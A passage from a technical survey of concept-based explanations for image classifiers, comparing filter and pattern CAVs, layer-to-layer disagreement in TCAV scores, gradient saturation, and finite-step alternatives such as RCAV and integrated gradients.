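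In their last experiment, they fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV, then measured accuracy on skin pictures that all carried a timestamp. Penalizing sensitivity along a better direction should remove more of the networks' dependence on the timestamp.

| Network | Before | SVM filter | Logistic filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
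| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

A filter can be badly wrong, but it isn't always. The pattern did best by a wide margin only on VGG16. On the brightened X-rays, the logistic filter was slightly more accurate than the pattern for the Vision Transformer (62% against 61%). For real sticking plasters on skin, all the methods gave nearly the same accuracy.

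### How often the choice matters

Two other comparisons found much less difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for hundreds of everyday concepts in networks trained on ImageNet. The cosine similarity of FastCAV and SVM directions averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. The TCAV results were also similar. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags, and the most prominent concept for "lionfish" in another network scored 0.78 with FastCAV and 0.73 with the SVM.

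*Probing the Probes* tested the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet50, using pictures of dogs instead of each class's own pictures. Scores were around 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. Filters and patterns gave strongly correlated scores across the classes, and most of the remaining difference was a small constant shift.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee this agreement. Two directions with a cosine of 0.85 are about 32 degrees apart, so they are guaranteed to give the same sign only if the gradient lies within 58 degrees of one of them. But in a space of 100,000 activations, a gradient is usually close to perpendicular to any given CAV. The agreement in these two studies may not hold for other networks and concepts.

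The number of examples may explain why Pahde and colleagues found a larger gap. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones against hundreds of thousands of activations. That is too few to learn which activations vary together, so the classifier can make little use of distractors and stays near the difference of means. They also show that FastCAV equals Fisher's discriminant when the noise is the same in all directions, though they call the assumptions strong. Another possible explanation is that the concepts differed, since a timestamp or the shape of a wing is a smaller signal than a dog. Nobody has separated these explanations. Neither of the two reassuring comparisons used networks with a known dependence, so they show that filters and patterns often agree, but not that both are right.

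There is little reason to prefer a filter for TCAV. The pattern takes less computation, has no settings to tune, and varies less from run to run. Martin and Weller recommended the difference of means in 2019, and it has become more common since 2025. Elisha and colleagues use it for their concept maps and cite Martin and Weller on its robustness. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background, and their results improved steadily as the penalised direction moved from a filter towards a pattern. Filters are still better for detecting whether a picture contains a concept.

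### Concepts that no single direction captures

Both filters and patterns assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Suppose that a layer represents vertical stripes by a large positive first activation and horizontal stripes by a large negative one, with plain pictures near zero. If the concept set contains equal numbers of each kind of stripe, the difference of means between striped and plain pictures is zero. Let the logit be $a_1^2$, so that stripes of either kind raise it. With the CAV $(1, 0)$, the sensitivity is $2a_1$, which is positive for vertical stripes and negative for horizontal ones. The TCAV score is then 0.5, the supposedly neutral value, even though stripes are the only feature that the logit depends on.

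Two methods from before 2025 tried to remove the assumption. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the direction with a region. An SVM with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, separates the concept set from the reference set, and the region is the part of activation space on the concept's side of the boundary. The paper's counterpart of the TCAV score, TCAR, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside that region. In the stripes example, the region would have two separate pieces, and a class of striped animals would score close to 1.

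In experiments with handwritten digits, heart recordings and bird photographs, concept activation regions identified concepts more accurately than linear classifiers did. TCAR also correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the true share of a class's examples that show the concept. However, that share is a property of the data, and TCAR doesn't use the logit. TCAR therefore measures whether the layer encodes the concept in a class's examples, not whether the network uses it.

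Concept Gradients keep the link to the output. Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), who introduced them in *Concept Gradient*, train a second function $g$, which may be nonlinear, to predict the concept. They then use the chain rule to estimate how fast the logit changes as $g$ changes. For one concept, and with $g$ reading the activations $a$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla g(a) \cdot \nabla h(a)}{\|\nabla g(a)\|^2}.$$

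If $g$ is linear, this estimate equals the ordinary conceptual sensitivity up to a positive factor. If $g$ is nonlinear, the concept's direction can vary between pictures. In the example with two kinds of stripes, if $g = a_1^2$, both gradients are $2a_1$ along the first activation. The estimate is then 1 for every striped picture, whereas the CAV gave mixed signs. On bird photographs labelled with attributes such as wing colour, Concept Gradients recovered more of each species' attributes than CAVs did. As with TCAR, the labels describe the birds, and a network might use other features to recognise a species.

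Concept Gradients solve the problem of curvature but not the problem of distractors. In the earlier example, the activations are $(s+n,\ n)$ and the logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$. The function $g = a_1 - a_2$ predicts the concept perfectly, so no training could improve it. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, which gives an estimate of $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$, although adding the concept raises the logit by 1. The estimate is wrong because even a perfect concept predictor is a filter. The formula follows the shortest change in activations that raises $g$, and real stripes may change the activations in a different way.

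More recent work shows that networks sometimes encode concepts in ways that no direction captures, though it is hard to say how often. After Fel and colleagues removed the linearly readable information about a concept from a vision network's activations, a quadratic reader, which can use squares and products of activations, could sometimes still recover the concept. Neither a difference of means nor a linear classifier would find it in such a case.

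### The example pictures define the concept

Calculating the pattern worked in the first example because the striped and plain pictures were equally bright on average. If the striped pictures are brighter by $\delta$ on average, the difference of means becomes $(1+\delta,\ \delta)$, and its product with the gradient is $1 + 3\delta$. If the striped pictures are darker, with $\delta = -0.5$, the product is $-0.5$ and the pattern's score also flips from 1 to 0. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise does not affect patterns if it is unrelated to the concept, a condition that sets of real photographs rarely meet.

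In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network using different collections of labelled pictures and got substantially different explanations, even for concepts with the same name. They recommended using example pictures that resemble the network's training data. They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network relies on those concepts.

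*Probing the Probes* later measured how much of a CAV can come from things that accompany a concept. For "horse", the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures that this classifier had wrongly labelled as horses, perhaps because they showed grass or hay, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other pictures without horses, so it never saw a horse in training. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this second way still recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The CAVs of the two classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

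A large part of an ordinary CAV may point towards things that often appear alongside the concept. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Like the shirts in the striped photographs, these associated features can cause misses and false alarms. Changing from a filter CAV to a pattern CAV doesn't fix this, and visualisations of the two were usually indistinguishable.

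Two changes did help. One was to train the CAV with masks that mark where the object is. For cars, this shifted the CAV from roads towards shiny metal. The other was to give each feature a single weight for the whole picture. An ordinary CAV has a separate weight for every position, so it can learn to rely on the corners of the picture. With single weights, the scores from different methods became very similar and were centred more closely on 0.5.

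A more direct method is to build pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. PAIR did this with sentences by swapping "actor" for "actress", and Pahde and colleagues did it with pictures by inserting timestamps. Each background then occurs once with the concept and once without it, so $\delta$ is zero and the difference of means is the average change the concept causes. Inserting timestamps takes a few lines of code, but removing a zebra's stripes without changing anything else in the picture is much harder.

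## Why do scores differ from layer to layer?

Each CAV belongs to a single layer, even if it comes from perfectly matched pairs of pictures. Testing stripes at ten layers therefore takes ten CAVs, and the ten scores can differ a lot. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for "zebra" at the layers of GoogLeNet. The average score across layers was 0.78 for stripes and 0.46 for dots, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.22. At one layer, stripes, zigzags and dots all scored high.

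Each layer has different activations, so the same example pictures give a different CAV at each layer. The part of the network above the layer also differs, so the logit depends on the activations in a different way.

### Following a direction through the network

Suppose an early layer has one activation, $s$, which measures how stripy a picture is. The next layer has two activations. The first, $b_1 = s$, responds to any stripes, and the second, $b_2 = \max(0, s-1)$, responds only to bold ones. The zebra logit is $b_1 - 3b_2$. The concept pictures all show boldly striped deckchairs with $s = 2$, the reference pictures have $s = 0$, and the zebra photographs have $s$ between 0.3 and 0.8.

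At the early layer, the CAV points towards larger $s$. A tiny step in that direction leaves $b_2$ at zero in every zebra photograph, so the logit rises at a rate of 1 and the TCAV score is 1. At the next layer, the concept pictures have activations $(2, 1)$ and the reference pictures $(0, 0)$, so the CAV, which is the difference of means scaled to length one, is $(0.89, 0.45)$. The gradient is $(1, -3)$, which gives $S = 0.89 - 1.34 = -0.45$ for every photograph and a TCAV score of 0.

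Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. A small increase in $s$ moves a zebra photograph's activations in the later layer along $(1, 0)$, whereas moving them along that layer's CAV also adds deckchair stripes.

The chain rule gives the general relation. Write $\phi$ for the part of the network between the two layers, and $J(a)$ for the matrix of its slopes at the activations $a$. Then

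$$S_1 = \nabla h_1(a) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(\phi(a)) \cdot J(a)\,v_1 .$$

A small step along the earlier layer's CAV, $v_1$, moves the later layer's activations in the direction $J(a)v_1$. So the sensitivity at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity at the later layer along $J(a)v_1$. The two layers' scores are sure to match if $J(a)v_1$ points the same way as the later layer's CAV, $v_2$, for every photograph.

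Nicolson and colleagues asked when a whole step along one CAV can have exactly the same effect as a whole step along the other. They call two CAVs consistent if

$$\phi(a + v_1) = \phi(a) + v_2$$

for all activations $a$. Differentiating both sides gives $J(a + v_1) = J(a)$, so the slopes of $\phi$ must repeat with every step of $v_1$. That is only possible if $\phi$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$. Ordinary layers are very unlikely to have this form. Take the common function that turns negative numbers into zero. A step of 1 from 5 raises its output by 1, and a step of 1 from −5 leaves its output at zero, so no fixed $v_2$ fits both.

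The researchers also measured the mismatch in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using steps of about 1% of the activations' average length. CAVs for stripes at two layers matched better than CAVs from random pictures did, but some mismatch remained even when they optimised the later vector to match the earlier one.

### How often the scores conflict

Two layers can give the same TCAV score without being consistent in this strict sense, because matching signs are enough to give the same score. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also compared the scores directly. For each concept and class, they took the share $p$ of layers whose score was above the average for random CAVs, and computed $|2p - 1|$. The result is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

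For 96 combinations of concept and class at eight layers of the ResNet-50, the agreement measure averaged 0.87, and about 14% of the combinations were at 0.5 or below. For a small network trained on Elements, a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes, it averaged 0.84, with 23% at 0.5 or below. Outright conflict between layers therefore affects a minority of combinations, but it is not rare. The measure is lenient in that it counts scores of 0.55 and 0.95 as full agreement.

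For the Elements class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive effect at one layer and a negative effect at the next, although a linear classifier could recognise crosses with over 93% accuracy at both. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive score for "tiger" at a late layer, while scores at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. Someone who tested only an earlier layer would have reported that stripes don't matter for tigers. However, stripes also had a positive score for "leopard" at the late layer, although leopards have spots. Without an independent measure of influence, we can't tell whether the earlier scores missed a real influence or the late score is mistaken.

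Such conflicts arise partly because CAVs with the same label can represent different things at different depths. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly activated their CAVs for "car". The images for early layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. Kim and colleagues had already found that linear classifiers recognised colours well throughout GoogLeNet but recognised objects better in higher layers. They also found that stripes affected the "zebra" class from the earlier layers on, whereas the link between an ethnic group and "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output.

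Kim and colleagues interpret scores from layers near the output as showing more direct influence. That is true in the sense that less computation lies between those layers and the logit, but it doesn't make their scores more accurate, as the deckchair example shows.

### Blended concepts and position in the picture

A CAV can also mix concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how often red and triangles occurred together. When any shape could be any colour, the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

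This affected the scores for the class "striped triangles". When colours, shapes and textures could combine freely, only stripes and triangles scored high. When only triangles could be red, red scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles and so didn't need colour. They are probably right, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. Red was reliable evidence for a triangle in that dataset, so a network could have used it as extra support without making errors. Repainting the triangles would have shown whether the network used colour.

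TCAV scores can also miss an influential concept because of where it appears in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs made from stripes on the left scored high, but CAVs made from stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random ones. If a concept influences the output only in one part of the picture, a concept set that shows it elsewhere can make it look unimportant.

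A CAV depends more on where the concept appears in the example pictures at some layers than at others. In a melanoma classifier, the CAV for dark picture corners had its largest weights at the corners in early layers. In later layers the weights were less concentrated there, and the linear classifier recognised dark corners less accurately. When the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, the scores became significant at more layers, so some of the earlier null results had depended on the layout of the example pictures.

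### When only a weighted sum is left

Near the output, the score changes in kind. If the rest of the network is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, then

$$h(a) = w \cdot a + b,$$

$$\nabla h(a) = w \quad \text{for every } a,$$

$$S(x) = w \cdot v \quad \text{for every } x.$$

All photographs have the same sensitivity, so each run's TCAV score is exactly 1 if $w \cdot v > 0$ and exactly 0 otherwise. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. The theorem applies to the pooled layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, where the network has averaged each feature over all positions and only a weighted sum remains. In ResNet and Inception, it also applies one layer earlier because averaging is linear.

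The score then contains one bit per run and does not measure the size of $w \cdot v$. It has no neutral value, so even an irrelevant concept scores 0 or 1 unless $w \cdot v$ is exactly zero. An average of 0.8 over several runs means that 80% of the *CAVs* pointed towards the class, and does not measure the share of photographs. If all 30 runs score 1, the standard deviation in the t-test is zero and the concept passes, however small its effect.

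For a mean-based CAV (a pattern), the result is simpler still. Up to a positive factor,

$$w \cdot v \propto w \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R) = \bar{h}_C - \bar{h}_R ,$$

where $\bar{h}_C$ and $\bar{h}_R$ are the average class logits of the concept set and the reference set. A score of 1 means that the striped pictures have a higher average zebra logit than the random pictures do. No zebra photograph enters the calculation, and nobody needs a CAV or a gradient to make it.

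Nicolson and colleagues had noticed the all-or-nothing scores and excluded such layers from their main experiments. Rahman and colleagues found the same scores at the last layers of two kinds of convolutional melanoma classifier. At those layers, the largest concept effect in a network trained on shuffled labels was 90% as big as in a typical real classifier, compared with 65% at middle layers. Aslam and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and made the pooled layer their default.

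### The pooled layer as a stand-in

Part of their argument is that scoring at the pooled layer takes less computation. One multiplication of vectors replaces a backward pass for every photograph, which cut running times by 13% to 32% in their tests. They propose using the pooled layer's score in place of scores from the last few layers before it, provided that the scores agree.

To measure agreement, imagine choosing a cutoff between 0 and 1 at random. Two scores lead to different verdicts only if the cutoff falls between them, so the probability of the same verdict is one minus the gap. Averaged over a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$, this gives the agreement score

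$$\bar{A}(l, l_p) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l_p}\big| ,$$

or one minus the mean absolute difference between layer $l$ and the pooled layer $l_p$.

Aslam and colleagues tested 50 combinations of class and concept on four architectures and five datasets. InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 classified faces (CelebA), skin lesions (ISIC), synthetic shapes (SCDB) and ImageNet photographs. RoBERTa, a language model, classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. For each image network, they compared five earlier layers with the pooled layer, which gives 15 agreement scores per image dataset.

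| Dataset | Mean-based CAVs: above 0.75 | SVM-based CAVs: above 0.75 | Lowest mean-based value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.200 |
| ISIC | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0.548 |
| SCDB | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.237 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.244 |

With mean-based CAVs, 45 of the 60 values exceeded 0.75. RoBERTa reached 1.000 at all five layers, against 0.44 to 0.70 with SVM-based CAVs.

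These figures are somewhat less impressive than they look. In ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the layer just before pooling has to agree with the pooled layer. Averaging over positions is linear, so the pooled difference of means equals the difference of the pooled means, and the same example pictures must give the same score at both layers. A value of 0.75 is also a modest standard, since the agreement would be 0.5 even if an earlier layer always scored a neutral 0.5 and the pooled layer always scored 0 or 1.

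On ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues tested only stripes, for several animal classes. In ResNet50, the agreement fell from 1.000 at the last block to 0.662 one block earlier and 0.244 three blocks before that. An agreement of 0.244 corresponds to an average gap of 0.756 between the two scores. Scores on the same side of 0.5 can differ by at most 0.5, so more than half of the pairs must have lain on opposite sides. Using the pooled layer as a stand-in for that block would therefore usually reverse the conclusion. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means is a poorer direction on ImageNet, and they recommend SVM-based CAVs for such cases because the resulting scores agree more between layers. But that agreement is a weak reason to choose a direction, since the scores at both layers can be wrong in the same way.

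Layers close to the output can also have low scores. The lowest value on CelebA came from the last layer of DenseNet121 before the final pooling stage. This may be because each layer of a DenseNet adds a few new features and the older ones bypass it, so a score at that layer may cover only the new ones.

### The necktie results

In one experiment, Aslam and colleagues showed how an SVM-based CAV can capture a concept at some layers but not at others. In CelebA, 99.35% of people with blond hair wear no necktie, so a network trained to recognise blond hair might treat a necktie as evidence against it. They trained 30 CAVs per layer to separate pictures with and without neckties, and computed scores for the class "not blond" at five layers of each image network.

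The mean-based CAVs scored 1.000 at all 15 layers without any variation between runs. The SVM-based CAVs scored between 0.87 and 1.00 at 12 layers but gave no significant result at the other three:

| Layer | SVM-based score | Mean-based score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, second-to-last dense layer | 0.521 ± 0.401 | 1.000 |
| DenseNet121, last dense layer | 0.452 ± 0.340 | 1.000 |
| InceptionV3, last layer before pooling | 0.533 ± 0.507 | 1.000 |

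Anyone who had tested one of these layers alone with an SVM would have reported neckties as unimportant.

The InceptionV3 result is the clearest. Only averaging and a weighted sum remain above that layer, so every run must score 0 or 1, and 16 ones and 14 zeros give exactly 0.533 ± 0.507. The SVM's direction was therefore little better than chance. After pooling, the SVM-based score was 1.000 in every run. The logit depends on the earlier layer only through the averages that pooling computes, so the signal was present at both layers. Before pooling, however, the SVM could weight each position separately and so use differences between positions that don't affect the logit.

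This is good evidence that SVM-based CAVs can miss a stable signal. The evidence that they missed an influential concept is weaker, because Aslam and colleagues inferred the network's dependence on neckties from a correlation in the data. At the pooled layer, the mean-based score of 1 means only that pictures with neckties have a higher average "not blond" logit. That would probably be true even of a network that used only hair, since hardly any of the people in the necktie pictures are blond. Adding neckties to portraits of the same people would show whether the network responds to the neckties themselves.

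### What to report when layers disagree

Averaging scores across layers can hide a concept's influence. If stripes score 1 at one layer and 0 at another, these two clear results average to a neutral 0.5. The benchmark study *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) averages only the layers that pass a significance test. This keeps meaningless CAVs out of the average but can exaggerate a concept's importance. If seven layers scored near 0.5 and failed the test, and one passed with a score of 0.95, the reported score would be 0.95, and readers would not know that it came from one layer in eight.

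He and colleagues trained a model that fuses the CAVs from all layers into one representation and then converts it back into a CAV for each layer. For zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the stripes score between layers fell from 0.185 to 0.042. But the training penalised this variation, so the drop shows only that the training worked. The zigzag score had averaged 0.65 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.23. After fusion it averaged 0.50, which indicates no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The high scores at some layers may have been spurious, but if they weren't, fusion hid a real effect at those layers. The method offers some protection against tampering. When He and colleagues altered the example pictures to inflate the score for dots at one layer, the ordinary score there rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

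No single depth is best for every network. When Elisha and colleagues varied the layer for their concept maps, the last layer gave the best maps in a convolutional network. In a Vision Transformer, the middle layer gave the best maps and the last gave the worst. CAV accuracy doesn't always help in choosing a layer. In the melanoma classifier of Nicolson and colleagues, rulers had a positive effect at one layer and a negative effect at a later one, though CAV accuracy at the two layers differed by less than 1%. The later layer was also the last block of a ResNet50, which they excluded elsewhere because every run at that kind of layer scores 0 or 1. They drew no conclusion about rulers, which seems right.

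Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that CAVs for related concepts have plausible similarities, and mapping the weights by position. In their own medical example, testing several layers wasn't enough. Scores for concepts such as irregular streaks were consistent across layers and matched what doctors would expect. But the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels were unusually similar when they should have pointed in different directions, probably because they shared a reference set. CAVs trained against random pictures didn't have this problem, but their accuracies were only 50–65%. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even if the scores were consistent.

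Rane and colleagues advise tracking a concept's importance from the first layers to the output. In their clean skin-cancer classifier, the encoding of the artificial microscope lens faded in later layers. In a classifier trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma pictures contained the lens, the encoding stayed strong up to the prediction. Shares of variation are easier to compare between layers than TCAV scores, but they don't measure a concept's effect on the output.

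The safest TCAV report gives the score at every layer tested, its spread between runs, the scores of random CAVs, and the accuracy of the linear classifier. It should also mark the layers where the score can only be 0 or 1 and give $w \cdot v$ there, which requires no extra computation. The user should choose the layers before seeing the scores and correct the significance level for the number of layers tested. If a concept scores high at one layer and low at the rest, the result is best reported as unresolved until someone has changed the concept in real images and measured the output.

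## When does a gradient miss an effect that a larger change reveals?

Even with a good CAV at a well-chosen layer, the conceptual sensitivity $S$ that Kim and colleagues defined describes only an infinitesimal step. For a step of length $\alpha$ along the unit CAV $v$, the logit of a smooth network changes by

$$h(a + \alpha v) - h(a) = \alpha S + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v + \text{remainder},$$

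where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the activations $a$, which describes how fast the slopes themselves change. TCAV uses only the first term. If only a weighted sum remains above the layer, the other terms are zero and $S$ describes a step of any length. Otherwise the error usually grows with the step.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies gradient estimates of the effect of replacing part of a language model's activations. It splits the error in the same way and corrects for the quadratic term. The correction assumes a smooth function, but many image networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at kinks. On a flat piece, $S$ and $H$ are both zero, even if the function changes beyond the next kink.

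### Saturation and thresholds

Let $c$ be the amount of a concept in a photograph, measured as distance along the CAV.

Suppose first that the logit is $5 \cdot \min(c, 1)$. Stripes raise it until $c$ reaches 1 and then have no further effect, which is called saturation. The zebra photographs show bold stripes, with $c = 2$, so the derivative is 0, but removing all the stripes lowers the logit from 5 to 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same example, without the factor of 5, to show that a gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the whole output.

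Now suppose that the logit is $5 \cdot \max(c - 1, 0)$, so stripes have no effect until $c$ exceeds 1, and that the photographs have $c = 0.5$. The derivative is again 0. Removing the stripes changes nothing, but increasing $c$ by 1, to 1.5, raises the logit by 2.5. The zero derivative correctly reflects that stripes contributed nothing to these predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network doesn't respond to stripes.

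A threshold can also make a weak effect look strong. At $c = 1.01$ the derivative is 5, although the stripes have added only 0.05 to the logit. If every photograph in a class were like this, the class would get a TCAV score of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a similar jump for a unit that stays at zero until its input reaches 10. Multiplying the gradient by the input is a common way to assign credit. Here, that credit jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 as the input passes 10, although the output hardly changes.

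Saturation is harder to resolve when it involves two inputs. Suppose the logit is $5 \cdot \min(c_1 + c_2, 1)$, where $c_1$ stands for stripes and $c_2$ for a zebra's upright mane, and both equal 1. The gradient is zero. Removing only the stripes, even with a perfect edit of the photograph, also leaves the logit unchanged, because the mane is enough to keep it at 5. The logit falls only if both disappear. The stripes would matter in a photograph where the mane is out of the frame.

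### How a zero counts

TCAV counts a zero sensitivity the same as a negative one, so a class of photographs scores 0 whether its stripes are saturated or below the threshold. Researchers, including Schnoor and colleagues, usually take a score of 0 to mean that the concept opposes the class. In both examples this interpretation is backwards, because more of the concept can raise the logit but never lower it.

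Other versions of the score treat zeros differently. If every sensitivity in a class is exactly zero, the results are:

| Rule | Score | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: count values above 0 | 0 | the concept opposes the class |
| Schnoor and colleagues: a zero gets half a vote | 0.5 | neutral |
| Robust CAVs (described below): count values of 0 or more, then subtract 0.5 | +0.5, the maximum | the concept supports the class |

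Counting an unchanged photograph as half a vote is the most sensible of these options, but it can still give an influential concept a neutral score. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) treats "unchanged" as a third outcome, alongside an increase and a decrease. A TCAV report could likewise give the share of photographs in each of the three categories. If 100% of them fall under "unchanged", the obvious next step is to try a larger change.

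Slopes close to zero cause a similar problem to exact zeros. If a tiny term is added to the saturated logit, making it $5 \cdot \min(c, 1) - 0.01c$, the sensitivity at $c = 2$ is $-0.01$ and the TCAV score is 0, although removing the stripes still lowers the logit by 4.98. If the added term is $+0.01c$ instead, the score is 1, so the sign of a negligible term determines the score.

*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) describes Robust TCAV, a method that ignores small sensitivities by applying a threshold of 0.05. It is unrelated to Robust CAVs. The threshold can filter out noise, but it can also discard the small gradient that remains when a concept is nearly saturated.

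### Flat regions in trained networks

Saturation also occurs outside toy examples. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined an Inception network while scaling photographs from black to full brightness. For most photographs, the network's output had levelled off by 20% of full brightness.

Part of this could come from the softmax function, which cannot raise a probability above 1. That flattening is harmless for TCAV because it shrinks the sensitivities without changing their signs. But the network's scores *before* the softmax and the outputs of intermediate layers also levelled off. The network was accurate, so good training had not prevented saturation. However, brightness is not a concept like stripes, and the experiment doesn't show how often a particular concept is saturated in photographs of its own class.

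Threshold effects arise in transformers, which process text and, as Vision Transformers, images. A transformer applies a softmax to a set of scores to compute attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other position. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $w$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/w)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The slope at that weight is about 0.001, so extrapolating from the gradient gives an increase of 0.007 when the score rises by 6.9, whereas the weight actually rises to about 0.5. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that gradient methods for language models have similar trouble with flat regions.

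### A finite step along the CAV

The direct remedy is to take a real step and run the rest of the network again. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, call their version Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). For a photograph $x$ and a class $k$, they compute

$$s(x) = p_k\big(f_l(x) + \alpha v\big) - p_k\big(f_l(x)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the part of the network that turns the activations of layer $l$ into the probability of class $k$. Unlike the early version of TCAV, which also took a full step, RCAV uses a vector of length one and lets the user set the step size $\alpha$.

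Nobody knows the true influence in a real application, so users can't tune $\alpha$ against it. Pfau and colleagues suggest a step size that gives values of $s$ between 0.001 and 0.1, the range they saw in their benchmarks with $\alpha = 10$. If users choose a separate step size for each concept this way, they can no longer compare the sizes of the effects, because a weak concept gets a longer step.

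In the threshold example, a forward step reveals the effect if it is long enough. A step of 0.4 brings $c$ to 0.9 and changes nothing, while a step of 1 raises the logit by 2.5. In the saturated example, no forward step changes the logit. A backward step does, but only if it is longer than 1, since the logit is still 5 at $c = 1$. RCAV as published steps forward only, so it can't detect the effect in the saturated example. Its class score would be the maximum of +0.5 because zeros count as positive, so an irrelevant concept with exactly zero effect would get the same score.

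To test the method, Pfau and colleagues built two image collections in which they could change the concept directly. In one, they gave all T-shirts a spiral texture and all other shirts a zigzag texture, trained a network on these images, and then blended zigzags into the spirals. In the other, they raised the contrast of cancerous lymph-node tissue before training and then changed the contrast of test images by 3%. They used the resulting change in the network's prediction as the standard. For pairs of images, they measured how often each method correctly identified the one whose prediction changed more, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

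| Collection | RCAV | TCAV sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing textures | 64% | 53% |
| Tissue contrast | 92% | 45% |

The gap between TCAV and RCAV on tissue contrast depends on the layer, and the 45% comes from an early one. RCAV still did better at three later layers, where it ordered 83% to 91% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68% to 70% for the TCAV sensitivities.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that a gradient is a poor approximation even for small changes. Their own test of step sizes, at the early layer, suggests a different explanation:

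| Step size | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

The average change is proportional to the step for steps up to 10, as expected from a derivative. The shortest step ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV at the same layer, so most of the advantage over TCAV remains when the step is close to infinitesimal.

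The more likely cause is that the two methods measured different quantities. RCAV measures a change in probability, as the benchmark does. Pfau and colleagues, in a later comparison, describe TCAV's measure as a cosine similarity, which does not depend on the gradient's length. Under that measure, two pictures get the same value if their gradients make the same angle with the CAV, even if one prediction is ten times as sensitive to the concept. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for measuring sensitivity in the units of the prediction, but only modest evidence for taking a long step.

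A longer step doesn't help if the direction is wrong. RCAV did worse on clothing, and Pfau and colleagues trace this to how the edits moved the activations. At three of the four layers they examined, a single direction described the effect of changing contrast better than that of changing texture. They had also trained the clothing network on blends of training pictures, which makes a network behave more regularly away from real data. Finite steps may be less reliable in networks trained without such blends.

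### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline, an input in which the features of interest are absent, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For the $i$-th input number, Sundararajan and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

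where $F$ is the output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. As *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains, this is the distance from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient on the way.

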